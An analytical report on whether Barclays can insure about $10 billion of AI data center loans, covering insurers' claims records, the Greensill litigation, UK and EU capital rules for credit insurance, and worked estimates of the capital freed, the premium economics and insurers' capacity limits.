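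The survey recorded 878 claims, worth about $2.9 billion, that became payable from 2021 to 2025. It includes only claims where the insurer "was contractually required to accept liability", so a claim that an insurer rejected as invalid would apparently not count unless the bank later won the dispute. The survey is therefore good evidence that insurers pay the claims they accept, but much weaker evidence of how often they reject claims.

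The typical claim was also very different from what a claim on an American data center would be. The average claim in 2025 was about $3.2 million, 65% of claims involved public-sector borrowers, and 63% came from sub-Saharan Africa. The survey doesn't list data hosting as an industry. A single claim of $240 million, as in the invented example, would equal more than half of the 2025 total, and insurers might examine it much more carefully than one for $3 million.

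The survey classed 94% of the claims as trade-related, but the definition of trade includes financing repaid from or secured on assets. Some data center loans might fit that definition, so the 94% figure doesn't necessarily make the record even less relevant to data centers.

Banks report similar results, telling IACPM that insurers paid 100% of their claims in 2023 and 2024. Project finance was a large part of what the banks insured, totaling $28.2 billion at the end of 2024, so insurers have plenty of experience with loans to companies that own a single project. IACPM did not audit the banks' answers, and the published results do not give the number of claims or show project finance claims separately.

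ITFA's *Credit Risk in Credit Insurance* (2024) describes a more detailed study by Global Credit Data, a nonprofit that collects loan-loss data from its member banks. Nine banks supplied records of more than 1,000 claims on 150 insured loans and other facilities that had defaulted. The banks lost nothing on the insured part in nominal terms, and no insurer defaulted along with the borrower. ITFA, which called the performance "flawless", had commissioned and paid for the study as part of a campaign for more favorable capital rules.

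The same study found that waiting for insurers to pay cost banks 6% of the insured part, after discounting the payments back to the date of default. ITFA's summary does not give the discount rate, so the length of the wait can only be estimated. A 6% loss corresponds to an average wait of about 15 months at a rate of 5% a year, or between eight and nine months at 9%. In the example, a 6% loss on the insured $240 million would be $14.4 million, even if the insurers paid everything they had promised.

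Global Credit Data's *GCD data shows 100% Recovery Rate for Loans with Insurance Guarantors* (2023) used an earlier and much smaller sample of 23 defaulted facilities from 2008 to 2020, and found full recovery on the insured part of each. This result is less convincing because the method assigned any loss to the uninsured part first. In the $400 million example, the loss is 30% of the loan and the uninsured part is 40%, so this method would show full recovery on the insured part even if the insurers had paid nothing. Global Credit Data also cautioned that insurers can reject claims or default, though neither had reduced recoveries in its sample.

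The European Banking Authority, which helps set the EU's banking rules, concluded that the data it had seen did not provide satisfactory evidence for changing how the capital rules treat insurance, according to ICISA, a trade body for credit insurers. ICISA found this unsurprising, since credit insurers have not become insolvent under the EU's current insurance rules and there is therefore little data on failure. That is a fair defense of the insurers, but it also means that the data cannot show how they would cope with a severe shock.

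Based on the records, insurers would probably pay an ordinary, well-documented claim from Barclays, perhaps after about a year. The records are much weaker evidence that insurers would pay several very large data center claims that arrived together.

### The Greensill dispute

Greensill Capital paid businesses' suppliers early and collected the money from the businesses later. Funds run by Credit Suisse bought notes backed by these debts. BCC, an underwriting agency, had issued trade credit insurance on the debts in the name of Insurance Australia Limited, part of Insurance Australia Group (IAG). Greensill collapsed in March 2021, shortly after BCC refused to renew the policies (Atkins, 2026, *Insurers avert Credit Suisse's giant Greensill claim*).

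Investors and the administrator of Greensill's own bank sued for about A$7 billion, according to *Greensill Bank AG v Insurance Australia Limited (Anti-Anti-Suit Injunction Application)* (Thawley, 2025), a ruling by the Australian judge handling the cases. That is about $4.9 billion at the September 2026 exchange rate, more than all the claims in five years of the Lloyd's Market Association's survey combined.

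The insurer denied that the policies were valid or that BCC had been authorized to issue them (Thawley, 2026, *Credit Suisse Virtuoso SICAV-SIF v Insurance Australia Limited (Expert Report)*). According to Atkins, the insurers also argued that Greensill had withheld information when it bought the cover. The insurers and other defendants said the Credit Suisse companies were partly responsible for their own losses. The written pleadings ran to more than 23,000 pages.

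The courts never decided who was right about the policies. IAG (2026) announced in May that it had settled the claims over Greensill Bank, which had a face value of about A$4 billion. *Insurance Australia Group Settles $2B Credit Suisse Lawsuit Over Greensill Collapse* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported a settlement of the A$2.8 billion Credit Suisse claims on 25 September. *IAG settles final Greensill proceeding* (Wood, 2026) reported that the last case, an A$170 million claim by the investment firm White Oak, ended in October.

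The settlement terms are all confidential, so outsiders can't tell what share of the A$7 billion the claimants recovered. The insurers may not have borne most of the cost. *Marsh picks up the biggest share of Greensill bill* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Marsh, Greensill's broker, was paying most of the Credit Suisse settlement. The Credit Suisse funds had accused Marsh of making misleading statements about the cover, and Marsh had set aside $425 million before the trial. Marsh is also one of the brokers now promoting credit risk insurance for AI loans.

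Barclays would be in a stronger position than the Credit Suisse funds. It would buy the policies itself, on loans it had made, and would know what it had told the insurers. The funds were "loss payees", entitled to receive claim payments under policies that Greensill had bought. If Greensill misled the insurers, the funds could lose their protection without having done anything wrong. A bank can also check that whoever signs a policy has the authority to sign it. A signed loan agreement with one borrower is also easier to verify than Greensill's programs for financing many companies' bills.

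The contrast is less clear with Greensill Bank, a German bank that was itself named as a policyholder. Its administrator began suing in 2021 and settled in 2026, which shows that a bank's own policies can also end up in court. A lender in that position would have had to carry the bad loans for about five years without knowing how much its insurance would pay. The Lloyd's Market Association's survey would leave out such claims for as long as the insurer denied liability.

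## When insurance reduces the capital a bank must hold

Barclays' insurance can reduce the regulatory capital it must hold only if the policy meets the legal tests for a guarantee. The bank can then apply the insurer's risk weight to the insured part of the loan and keep the borrower's risk weight on the rest. If the policy fails any of the tests, the bank still has protection against losses but must hold as much capital as before.

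The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, sets the tests. Its guidance document *Credit risk mitigation* (2024) confirms that banks may treat credit insurance as a guarantee if it works like one. The tests are in the PRA Rulebook, and a revised version takes effect on 1 January 2027, so any policy Barclays buys would run almost entirely under the revised rules.

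### Replacing the borrower's risk weight with the insurer's

Suppose a bank lends £100 million to a company that is building a data center. The UK, the EU and the US each adapt a set of international capital rules called the Basel standards. Under these, the standard risk weight is 130% for an unrated project still under construction and 50% for a claim on an insurer rated A. If A-rated insurers cover 60% of the loan, the bank combines the two weights in proportion:

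(£40 million × 130% + £60 million × 50%) ÷ £100 million = 82%

The loan now adds £82 million to the bank's risk-weighted assets instead of £130 million.

Cover from a better-rated insurer reduces the bank's capital requirement further. Insurers rated AA would have a risk weight of 20%, which would bring the risk weight for the whole loan down to 64%. When several insurers share the cover, the bank weights each one's part separately, so a downgrade of one insurer can raise the bank's capital requirement even if nothing has changed at the data center. Cover from an insurer with no credit rating doesn't reduce the requirement under this method, although a bank that uses its own models may rely on its own rating of the insurer.

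Insurance does not reduce the capital a bank must hold if the borrower is as creditworthy as the insurer. A corporate loan to a hyperscaler rated AA already has a standard risk weight of 20%, so cover from an A-rated insurer would not reduce it, and the bank could ignore the policy when calculating its capital. If Barclays is mainly trying to free up capital, the loans it wants to insure are more likely to be to project companies or neoclouds than to hyperscalers. If it is trying to stay within a sector limit, they could be to any of these borrowers.

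### What the policy has to promise

The PRA Rulebook sets the following main conditions:

- The bank has a direct claim on the insurer.
- A written contract states clearly what the insurer has to pay.
- The insurer cannot cancel the policy, shorten it or change its terms to the bank's disadvantage.
- The insurer cannot charge more because the borrower has become weaker.
- The insurer has to pay in a timely manner after the borrower fails to, and cannot make the bank pursue the borrower first.
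- The policy covers everything the borrower owes, including interest and fees. If it leaves something out, the bank must give the policy a lower value.
- The bank can enforce the policy in every relevant country and has an independent legal opinion to support this.

A clause that lets the insurer cancel or delay payment disqualifies the policy only if the bank cannot control what triggers it. For example, a policy can let the insurer cancel for unpaid premiums, because the bank controls whether it pays them. The PRA's guidance takes a similar view of the duties to disclose material information and to keep part of the risk uninsured, and lists all three as risks that the bank has to manage.

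Some common terms are harder to reconcile with the conditions. If a policy lapses when the lenders change a syndicated loan without the insurers' consent, the other lenders could outvote the bank and end its cover, so the policy might not qualify. Exclusions for nuclear incidents raise a similar problem, because the bank cannot control whether one happens. The 2024 guidance does not directly address such exclusions, so the bank's lawyers must judge whether they prevent a policy from qualifying.

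The guidance also requires the policy to leave "no practical scope" for the insurer to dispute or reduce what it owes. But under the Insurance Act 2015, insurers can reduce a claim if the bank made an honest mistake in what it told them. A bank therefore has reason to negotiate a policy without that right, both to be paid in full and to get capital relief.

A policy that paid only after the bank had sold the data center would probably not qualify for capital relief, because the bank would have to pursue the borrower first. Under the rules, the bank can still get that relief if the insurers take over the borrower's future payments and make each one when it falls due, instead of paying everything at once.

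### How quickly is "timely"?

In 2018 the PRA proposed that a guarantor should have to pay within days. Clifford Chance's *PRA consults on interpretation of eligibility criteria for unfunded credit risk mitigation* (2018) warned that this could affect protection banks already had, because insurance policies typically take longer to pay out. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, also objected, arguing in *Good intentions go awry* that the proposal could have serious unintended consequences for a tool that banks used for sound risk management.

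The PRA had good reason to worry about delay. Its *Credit risk mitigation* (2019), which followed the consultation, reported that some banks had held less capital because they were relying on credit insurance, and had then gone unpaid for long periods because of disputes with the insurer. The PRA responded by expecting banks to identify and manage the risks in each policy. Two years later, Greensill's collapse led to a similar but much larger dispute.

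The 2024 guidance sets no deadline in days, so some waiting period may be allowed, such as the 180 days in the earlier example, but a bank can't be sure how long it can be. The rulebook allows up to 24 months for protection on residential mortgages, but a data center lender cannot use that exception.

The long waits for payment in the claims data do not necessarily disqualify the policies, because the condition concerns when the contract requires the insurer to pay. A bank should not use a policy to reduce its capital if the contract lets the insurer wait too long. If the contract meets the condition but the insurer breaches it by paying late, the bank has a claim against the insurer.

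Even a policy that meets every condition may not reduce a bank's required capital by the full amount. The PRA can require the bank to hold additional capital for risks that remain, such as the possibility that the bank will breach its own duties under the policy. The bank must also have systems to manage concentration, which matters if the same few insurers cover many of its data center loans.

### Standard weights, own models and project categories

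The 130% in the example is a standard risk weight, which the regulator sets based on the type of loan and any credit rating. Large banks calculate the risk weights of many loans in other ways, so insurance can reduce the capital they must hold by a very different amount.

| Method | Risk weight without insurance | Risk weight on the insured part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard risk weights | Fixed by the regulator | The standard weight for a claim on the insurer |
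| The bank's own models | Calculated from the bank's estimates of risk | Recalculated using the insurer's probability of default |
| Project categories | Fixed by the regulator for each category | The insurer's weight, under one of the methods above |

Under the PRA Rulebook, a bank needs the PRA's permission to use its own models. The main inputs are the probability that the borrower will default and the loss given default (LGD), which is the share of the loan the bank would then lose. For the insured part of a loan, the bank replaces the borrower's probability of default with the insurer's.

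The risk weight also rises in proportion to the LGD. The UK rules let the bank use either the LGD of the loan without insurance or the LGD it would have to use for a direct claim on the insurer. Suppose the bank expects to lose 25% of a data center loan after selling the site, while the standard LGD for a claim on an insurer is 45%. The risk weight on the insured part would then be 1.8 times as high with the insurer's LGD as with the loan's.

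Regulators created the project categories because projects default too rarely for many banks to model them reliably. The bank rates each project as strong, good, satisfactory or weak, and the Basel standards give these categories risk weights of 70%, 90%, 115% and 250%. If A-rated insurers with a risk weight of 50% cover 60% of a loan to a project rated good, the weight for the whole loan falls from 90% to 66%. This drop of 24 percentage points is half the drop in the example that began at 130%. Insuring a weak project would lower the weight much more, but insurers would be much less willing to cover it.

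Barclays has not said which method it uses to calculate capital requirements for the loans it wants to insure, so it is hard to estimate from the $10 billion figure how much capital the insurance could free.

### What changes in January 2027

The PRA's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026), published in January, set out the final version of the revised UK rules, known as Basel 3.1. The PRA had postponed the start by a year, partly because it did not know when other major countries would adopt the standards. The conditions for guarantees largely carry over from the old law, so the changes to the loans' own risk weights matter more for data centers.

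Banks will lose permission to use their own models for income-producing real estate, which broadly means property loans that the borrower repays from rent. They will have to use standard risk weights unless the PRA allows them to use the categories. A loan for a single-tenant data center might count as either income-producing real estate or project finance, depending on its details. Loans for two similar sites could therefore have different risk weights, so insuring them could save different amounts of capital.

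The rules also introduce an output floor, which prevents a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below a set percentage of the total under standard weights. The Basel standards set the floor at 72.5%, and the UK is phasing it in. If the floor determines how much capital a bank needs, the capital saved by insurance depends on the standard weights, even for loans that the bank models itself.

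A third change in the new rules removes the discount banks currently get on the risk weights of qualifying infrastructure loans. The PRA will reduce another part of banks' requirements by a matching amount so that the overall requirements don't rise. It is unclear how many AI data centers would qualify as infrastructure. The change may help explain why Barclays expects one of its capital requirements to fall once the new rules take effect.

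### When the policy ends before the loan

A bank can insure a five-year loan for only three years, but the policy then counts for less. The PRA Rulebook gives this formula:

recognized share = (t − 0.25) ÷ (T − 0.25)

Here T is the number of years left on the loan, capped at five, and t is the number of years left on the policy, capped at T. A three-year policy on a five-year loan gives 2.75 ÷ 4.75, or about 58%. If the policy covers 60% of the loan, the bank can treat only about 35% as insured. In the £100 million example, the risk weight would fall from 130% to 102% rather than to 82%.

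The recognized share also shrinks as the policy runs down.

| Time since the policy began | Years left on the policy (t) | Years left on the loan (T) | Recognized share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 5 | 58% |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 47% |
| 2 years | 1 | 3 | 27% |
| 2 years 9 months | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0% |

If a bank has used the freed capital to make new loans, those loans may still be outstanding as the capital requirement on the old loan rises again over the three years. The bank then has to find more capital, extend the policy or cut its lending elsewhere.

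Annual policies count for very little under the formula. A one-year policy on a five-year loan initially counts for about 16% of its full amount and drops to nothing after nine months. A policy with an original term of less than a year does not count at all if the loan runs longer than the policy.

The bank must use the earliest date the policy might end. A five-year policy can therefore count as a three-year one if its terms give the bank a reason to cancel early, such as a premium that jumps after year three. For the loan, the bank must use the longest time the borrower could have to repay. A borrower's right to extend the loan by a year would probably lengthen T and reduce the recognized share.

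The five-year maximum can also work in the bank's favor. A five-year policy on a seven-year loan counts in full at the start because t and T are both five, even though the bank would have no insurance when the borrower had to refinance at the end of year seven. A year after signing, with four years left on the policy and six on the loan, the share that counts would fall to 79%.

### The European argument over insurers' losses

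The UK inherited its conditions from EU law, so the two systems remain similar. The main EU dispute is over the standard loss given default (LGD) of 45% that banks may have to use for the insured part of a loan. EU lawmakers asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) to examine whether the rules were too strict on credit insurance.

The EBA found too little evidence to justify a change. It also concluded that the rules treat credit insurance no worse than other promises to pay, such as a bank guarantee.

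ICISA's *EBA publishes report long awaited report on the use of credit insurance* adds that the EBA was concerned that trouble at an insurer could spread to the banks relying on it. ICISA replied that both industries already have robust rules. The EBA still expected insurance to reduce capital requirements for banks that use the regulator's loss given default (LGD) figures, though by less than before.

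Trade bodies have kept pressing for a lower LGD. ITFA (2025) argued that the prescribed LGD is at least twice what the data support. It cited the 6% loss from the Global Credit Data study and a loss of at most 22% on money lent directly to insurers, and it also estimated losses in a downturn. In 2026 an industry submission to the EBA, *Response to discussion on the simplification and assessment*, proposed an LGD of 22.5% for banks that hold credit risk insurance policies. That would halve the modeled risk weight on the insured part of a loan where banks must now use 45%.

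The 6% figure is weak support for this proposal because it reflects the cost of waiting for insurers that did pay, while the 45% is an assumption about what a bank would lose if the insurer also defaulted. The 22% figure is a better comparison because it concerns insurers that failed to pay their own debts. The industry also reasonably argues that a bank with a policy should lose less than a lender to the same insurer, since policyholders usually rank ahead of ordinary creditors when an insurer fails. But insurers fail so rarely that both sides have little evidence, and the estimates are of little use for judging losses in a crash that hits many data center loans at once.

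### The United States and Marsh's campaign

American banks get no such capital relief, so they have traditionally relied more on other instruments, as Azi Larsen of Marsh told Duarte and Johnson.

One obstacle is the American definition of an eligible guarantor. It excludes insurers that mainly sell credit protection, and it requires other companies to have their own investment-grade debt outstanding. An insurance group's parent company may have issued such debt, while the subsidiary that signs the policy has none.

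Marsh is lobbying US regulators to let banks hold less capital against insured loans, and Larsen said in November that she hoped for "a positive answer" by the end of the year. Marsh would benefit directly, since it arranges this insurance for project finance, including data centers. Still, if a policy would meet the UK's conditions, it is hard to see why a bank in New York should have to hold as much capital against the insured loan as it would without the policy. American regulators could reasonably answer that the record of prompt payment comes mostly from much smaller claims.

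The Federal Reserve is close to completing new bank capital rules. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) describes three proposals that the Fed and two other regulators issued in March 2026, which replaced an unpopular 2023 plan. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said on 10 November that the Fed would complete the rules in the coming weeks. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that it was still preparing to do so.

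The Fed's board is due to vote on the final rules on 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). As of 6 December, the existing rules still applied, and it was not publicly known whether the final ones would give Marsh what it wants. The expected package includes a lower capital surcharge for the biggest banks and new risk-based requirements for midsize and large ones. Either could reduce the pressure on American banks' capital without changing how the rules treat insurance.

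The Fed's decision could affect Barclays even though the bank's group capital ratio follows UK rules. An American subsidiary that held some of the loans would also have to meet US requirements, and insurance might not reduce the capital those require. If the Fed does allow capital relief, American banks will have a new reason to buy the same cover, from many of the same insurers Barclays has been approaching.

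## How much new lending the cover could make room for

Nobody has reported how much new lending Barclays wants the insurance to make room for, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Insuring $10 billion of loans would make room for another $3 billion to $4.8 billion of uninsured lending under fairly ordinary assumptions, but for none under less favorable ones.

### The calculation for $10 billion of loans

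If the policy passes the legal tests, the bank can use the insurer's risk weight for the insured part of each loan. The reduction in risk-weighted assets (RWA) is then:

RWA freed = loans × insured percentage × (borrower's risk weight − insurer's risk weight)

Suppose Barclays insures 60% of every loan and all the borrowers have a risk weight of 100%. The 60% fits the one term reported by Claims Journal, cover for more than half the risk on some of the loans. If the insurers are rated A, with a standard risk weight of 50%, the result is:

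$10 billion × 60% × (100% − 50%) = $3 billion

Insurers rated AA have a standard risk weight of 20%, which raises the result to $4.8 billion. To get the capital freed, the table multiplies the result by a CET1 ratio of 13.5%, the middle of Barclays' target range.

| | Insurers rated A | Insurers rated AA |
|---|---|---|
| RWA freed | $3 billion | $4.8 billion |
| CET1 capital freed | $405 million | $648 million |
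| New lending if uninsured | $3 billion | $4.8 billion |
| New lending if insured on the same terms | $4.3 billion | $9.2 billion |

The last row is higher because an insured loan uses less of the freed room than an uninsured one. Each new dollar of insured lending adds 70 cents to RWA with A-rated insurers, or 52 cents with AA-rated insurers, instead of a dollar.

A different capital target would barely change how much more the bank could lend. At 14%, the A-rated cover would free $420 million of capital instead of $405 million, but each new loan would also need more capital, so the bank could still make $3 billion of new loans.

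The $9.2 billion figure is the least realistic. Barclays would have $19.2 billion of loans, and insurers would cover $11.5 billion of that, almost twice as much as in the original plan. Insurers may not be willing to sell that much cover. Barclays would bear the default risk on $7.7 billion, less than the $10 billion it started with, but it would depend heavily on the insurers being able to pay.

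### What would make the gain smaller

The borrower's risk weight matters most. In the next table, the insured percentage stays at 60%, and the new loans are assumed to be uninsured and to have the same risk weight as the old ones.

| Type of borrower | Risk weight | New lending, A-rated insurers | New lending, AA-rated insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated project under construction | 130% | $3.7 billion | $5.1 billion |
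| Unrated project in operation | 100% | $3 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Project in the "strong" category | 70% | $1.7 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Company rated A | 50% | None | $3.6 billion |
| Company rated AA | 20% | None | None |

With AA-rated insurers, the room for new lending shrinks slowly as the borrowers get safer. Insuring safer loans reduces risk-weighted assets (RWA) by less, but new loans of the same kind also add less RWA. With A-rated insurers, the room for new lending shrinks quickly and disappears once the borrower is as creditworthy as the insurer.

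Barclays might also insure less than 60% of some loans. If it insured half of the $10 billion at 60% and the other half at 30%, A-rated cover would free $2.25 billion of RWA in the 100% case. If insurers refused the second half, the cover would free $1.5 billion.

Policies that expire before the loans would also reduce the gain. A three-year policy on a five-year loan initially counts for only 58% of the amount it covers, so the $3 billion would start at about $1.7 billion.

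Finally, some borrowers may not have drawn their full loans yet. Under the Basel standards, a bank typically counts 40% of any amount it has promised but not paid out. If Barclays had paid out half of the $10 billion, the loans would count as $7 billion, and the insurance would free $2.1 billion of RWA. If the policies also lasted three years, it would free about $1.2 billion.

### How much this would matter to Barclays

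In October, Barclays kept its full-year forecast of a group CET1 ratio of 13% to 14%, while analysts expected 14.2% (杨, 2026, *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估*).

At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the $3 billion to $4.8 billion of freed RWA is £2.3 billion to £3.7 billion, or at most 1% of the group's £365 billion. If Barclays did not use this room for new loans, its CET1 ratio would rise from about 14.0% after the July buyback to between 14.1% and 14.2%. The insurance would offset at most a fifth of the £19 billion to £26 billion that Barclays expects new rules to add to its RWA in 2027.

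Barclays could also find that much capital more simply by canceling a share buyback. The insurance would free about £310 million to £500 million, and Barclays announced a £500 million buyback in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Morningstar's *Barclays announces GBP500 million buyback amid "solid" first quarter* (2026). Canceling a buyback of that size would have required no premium, and the capital would not have depended on a policy that expires. A shortage of capital across the whole group is therefore unlikely to be the reason for the plan.

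The investment bank has less room. Its RWA of roughly £200 billion, which Barclays intends to hold steady, is about 55% of the group's total. Barclays' guidance was for that share to be 50% in 2026, according to Zacks' *Barclays Q3 earnings dip y/y as costs, credit impairment charges rise*. To reach 50% without shrinking the investment bank, the group would need total RWA of £400 billion.

Barclays has been directing its growth outside its investment bank. On its results call for 2025, management said the bank had used £20 billion of a planned £30 billion of RWA for growth in its home market, according to Statementdog's *Barclays PLC (BCS) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call. An investment banker there who wants to make another large data center loan may therefore have to free up RWA within the division. Even $3 billion of freed RWA would be enough for 15 loans of $200 million at a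 risk weight of 100%.

### Limits other than capital

Freeing capital allows more lending only if no other limit stops the bank first. Insurance eases some of these limits and leaves others unchanged.

| Limit | Does insurance ease it? |
|---|---|
| Exposure to one borrower | Yes, but exposure to the insurers rises |
| Internal sector limit | Only if the bank leaves out the insured part when it measures its exposure |
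| Leverage ratio | No |
| Cash to fund new loans | No |

The Basel standards cap a bank's exposure to a single borrower, or a group of closely linked ones, at 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is CET1 plus certain bonds that can absorb losses. The Barclays group has about £52 billion of CET1 alone, so its legal limit is at least £13 billion. Few data center borrowers could come close to that.

Banks usually set much lower limits of their own to contain the loss from any one borrower. In the first quarter of 2026, a single borrower cost Barclays' investment bank £228 million, Morningstar reported. That was more than 25% of the group's total charge for bad loans in the period.

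When a bank insures a loan, it can count the insured part as exposure to the insurers instead of to the borrower. That exposure can build up quickly if the same companies insure every loan. For example, if four insurers each covered 15% of $10 billion in loans, Barclays would have $1.5 billion of exposure to each insurer.

A bank chooses how to measure its exposure to data centers against its sector limit. If it counts only the risk it keeps, insuring 60% of $10 billion makes $6 billion of room under that limit, regardless of risk weights. That is twice the room that cover from A-rated insurers creates under the capital rules in the main example.

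To use all $6 billion for uninsured loans with a risk weight of 100%, Barclays would have to find room elsewhere for another $3 billion of risk-weighted assets. If Barclays counts the full loan toward its sector limit despite the insurance, the policy makes no room under that limit.

The **leverage ratio** compares Tier 1 capital with a bank's total exposures, without adjusting for risk. Insurance does not reduce those exposures, and a new $3 billion loan adds the full $3 billion.

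The UK set its minimum at 3.25% in 2017, with extra buffers for the largest banks. At that minimum, $3 billion of new loans needs $97.5 million of Tier 1 capital. The same loans need $405 million of CET1 under the risk-weighted rules at a 13.5% target, so the leverage ratio is unlikely to be the tighter limit. It would become tighter for loans with a risk weight below about 24%, such as loans to a hyperscaler rated AA. (This is a rough comparison, because it mixes two measures of capital and ignores the buffers.)

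Barclays reported a leverage ratio of 5.4% at the end of September for its subsidiary Barclays Bank PLC and some of that company's own subsidiaries. The ratio doesn't cover the whole group, but it suggests that this part of Barclays had some room for new lending.

Selling a loan gives a bank cash it can lend again, but insurance pays out only if the borrower defaults, so a bank that insures its loans has to fund new lending with deposits or by borrowing.

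Barclays does not seem to be short of cash. The liquidity coverage ratio compares the assets a bank could quickly turn into cash with the net amount it might have to pay out during 30 days of stress. At the end of September it was 141.7% for Barclays Bank PLC, well above the usual minimum of 100%. But the ratio is a poor guide to what Barclays would pay to fund a five-year loan.

### Whether the premium is worth paying

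If the premium were 1% of the insured amount, as in the earlier example of a single policy, insuring $6 billion of the $10 billion would cost Barclays $60 million a year. If 0.5% of such loans defaulted each year and lenders lost 30% of each defaulted loan, the insurers would bear an average of $9 million of losses a year. Barclays' net cost would then be $51 million a year.

With A-rated insurers, Barclays could use the freed capital to lend another $3 billion. Suppose the new loans pay 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate, the margin on CoreWeave's investment-grade loan, and Barclays can borrow at the benchmark. The loans would earn $67.5 million a year, or $63 million after average losses. Barclays would come out $12 million ahead, before tax and running costs.

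That is a thin margin on $3 billion of lending. Barclays would break even at a premium of 1.2%, or less after running costs. With AA-rated insurers, the extra lending would be $4.8 billion, so the bank could pay about 1.8%. But if the loans had a risk weight of 70% and the insurers were rated A, it would lose about $15 million a year at the original 1% premium.

The new loans would also miss Barclays' profit targets, even if the insurance were free. Earning $63 million on $405 million of capital is a return of 15.6% before tax, or 11.2% after tax at an assumed rate of 28%. Barclays is aiming for a return on tangible equity, a similar measure, of more than 12% in 2026 and more than 14% in 2028.

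The plan makes more sense if lending helps Barclays win other work from the same clients, such as arranging their bond sales. The investment bank had income of £3.1 billion in the third quarter, according to *Barclays to axe 5,000 jobs in 2026 after banking on AI savings* (Norman, 2026). At that rate it earns about 6% of its RWA a year before costs, nearly three times the margin on the loans in this example. Much of that income comes from trading, so it is only a rough guide to what an extra data center loan might bring in. Still, a fairly small amount of extra fees could cover the premium, since $30 million a year would equal 1% of the new lending.

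Barclays may also be willing to pay for protection against a bad year. If a tenth of the $10 billion defaulted at once and lenders lost 30% of that amount, the loss would be $300 million. The insurers would bear $180 million of it, equal to three years of premiums.

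## How much data center risk insurers can take

Insurers have been selling more credit cover to banks, but by May 2026 several had little or no capacity left for data centers. Barclays could therefore fail to find enough insurers willing to sell it a policy, even if the policy meets every legal requirement and is worth its price.

### Who sells the cover

Banks buy credit risk insurance from specialist teams at large insurance companies and from syndicates at Lloyd's of London. A syndicate is a pool of investors' money that backs the policies its managers sell. Agencies such as BCC, from the Greensill case, also sell policies in insurers' names. The broker Gallagher's *Structured Credit and Political Risk Insurance Market Update* (2026) lists AXIS, Canopius, Chaucer and Liberty among the firms with teams in this market.

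Many insurers pass part of their risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. Suppose four insurers each cover $60 million of a loan, and each passes half of that to the same reinsurer. The reinsurer has $120 million at risk on one borrower, and if the reinsurer failed, it would hurt all four insurers at once. The bank may not know that the insurers share a reinsurer.

An insurer normally limits how much it covers for each borrower and each industry, and how long its policies last. For example, an insurer with hypothetical limits of $50 million per borrower and $500 million for data centers could sell ten policies of the largest size. It would then have to turn away data center loans until borrowers repaid or policies expired. It could not make room by canceling policies that banks use for capital relief.

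The limit on policy length means the insurer doesn't have to predict the distant future, which is especially hard to do for loans secured by chips. Alex Wolfson, a credit specialist at Marsh, told CNBC in April 2026 that lenders typically want assets to outlast the loan "by a comfortable margin", and that the short useful life of GPUs makes that harder to count on. Insurers have the same reason to prefer short policies. But Barclays would lose much of the capital relief if it covered a five-year loan with a three-year policy.

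### Room for a single loan

Insurers have enough capacity to cover most individual data center loans. In March 2026, Gallagher put the market's total capacity for one transaction with a government borrower at more than $4 billion for the first time, and said capacity for private borrowers was "not far behind".

Those totals add up each insurer's maximum, which insurers seldom offer. In *Credit and Political Risk Insurance Capacity Survey and Market Update 2025*, Stuart Ashworth (2025) of the broker WTW, also known as Willis, described "large theoretical capabilities which are very rarely deployed". Ashworth wrote that an insurer that only ever takes $30 million or $50 million of a deal doesn't need a theoretical limit of $150 million. WTW recorded the limits of 75 insurers in 2025, up from 67 in 2024.

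If each insurer will take $50 million, two could cover 60% of the roughly $133 million that Barclays was due to arrange for Princeton Digital Group in 2025. Mason estimates that the average American data center loan that year was $1.2 billion. At $50 million each, covering 60% of that would take 15 insurers, which would require a lot of negotiation but is possible in a market of 75 insurers.

The very largest loans could need more cover than the market can provide, because an insurer has to count the cover it sells to every bank that lent to the same borrower. If all the lenders to the $18 billion New Mexico project insured 60% of their shares, they would need $10.8 billion of cover on one project, more than twice the roughly $4 billion that the whole market could theoretically provide. A bank that approached insurers late might find that other lenders to the project had already taken the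 available cover.

### Why the sector limit is tighter

Willis published the next edition of its survey in May 2026. Claims Journal reported that insurers had taken on more data center finance, but several sellers of "non-trade" cover told Willis they were "approaching sector limits" or "already full on data center exposure". Non-trade cover is for loans that do not finance the purchase or sale of goods. Gallagher tracks this cover separately because many insurers have different limits for it, so the $4 billion total may overstate what is available for a data center loan.

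"Several" could mean a handful of small insurers or most of the big ones, but other people in the market described the same problem. Wolfson told CNBC in April that insurers protecting data center lenders were starting to hit limits, and Duarte and Baigorri reported in October that some insurers had nearly exhausted their capacity. The warnings from Willis and Marsh seem fairly credible because both are brokers, which earn money by placing policies and have little reason to tell clients that the market is full. They may, however, have an interest in promoting new products to get around the shortage.

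However, two other insurers, Coface and Allianz, said they had no concerns about capacity for the moment, according to Global Trade Review's *Risk, reframed* (2026), published in September. Coface mainly insures companies against unpaid customer bills, so its answer is weak evidence about five-year loans to data centers. Howden Re (2026), a reinsurance broker, found that new capacity had largely matched rising demand from banks and companies in 2025.

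These accounts are compatible because an insurer can have plenty of room to insure bank loans in general and still refuse to cover another data center. Gallagher reported that competition had pushed premiums, measured as a share of the bank's margin on the loan, well below their historic levels in many cases. Barclays may not get such prices for data centers if only a few insurers are still willing to cover them.

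HSBC's experience may show what insurers prefer. Duarte and Baigorri reported that the bank first assessed insurers' appetite for a portfolio of only data center loans. By late October it was instead discussing a series of project finance deals, only some of which were related to AI. The reporters did not explain the change, and HSBC said its exposure to data centers was small. But an insurer with little room left for data centers would find a mixed group of loans easier to cover, so Barclays might do better if it offered other loans as well.

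### Could insurers supply $5 billion?

If Barclays wanted insurers to bear more than half the risk on all $10 billion of loans, it would need more than $5 billion of cover. That figure is an inference, because the one source who mentioned a share above 50% was talking about only some of the loans.

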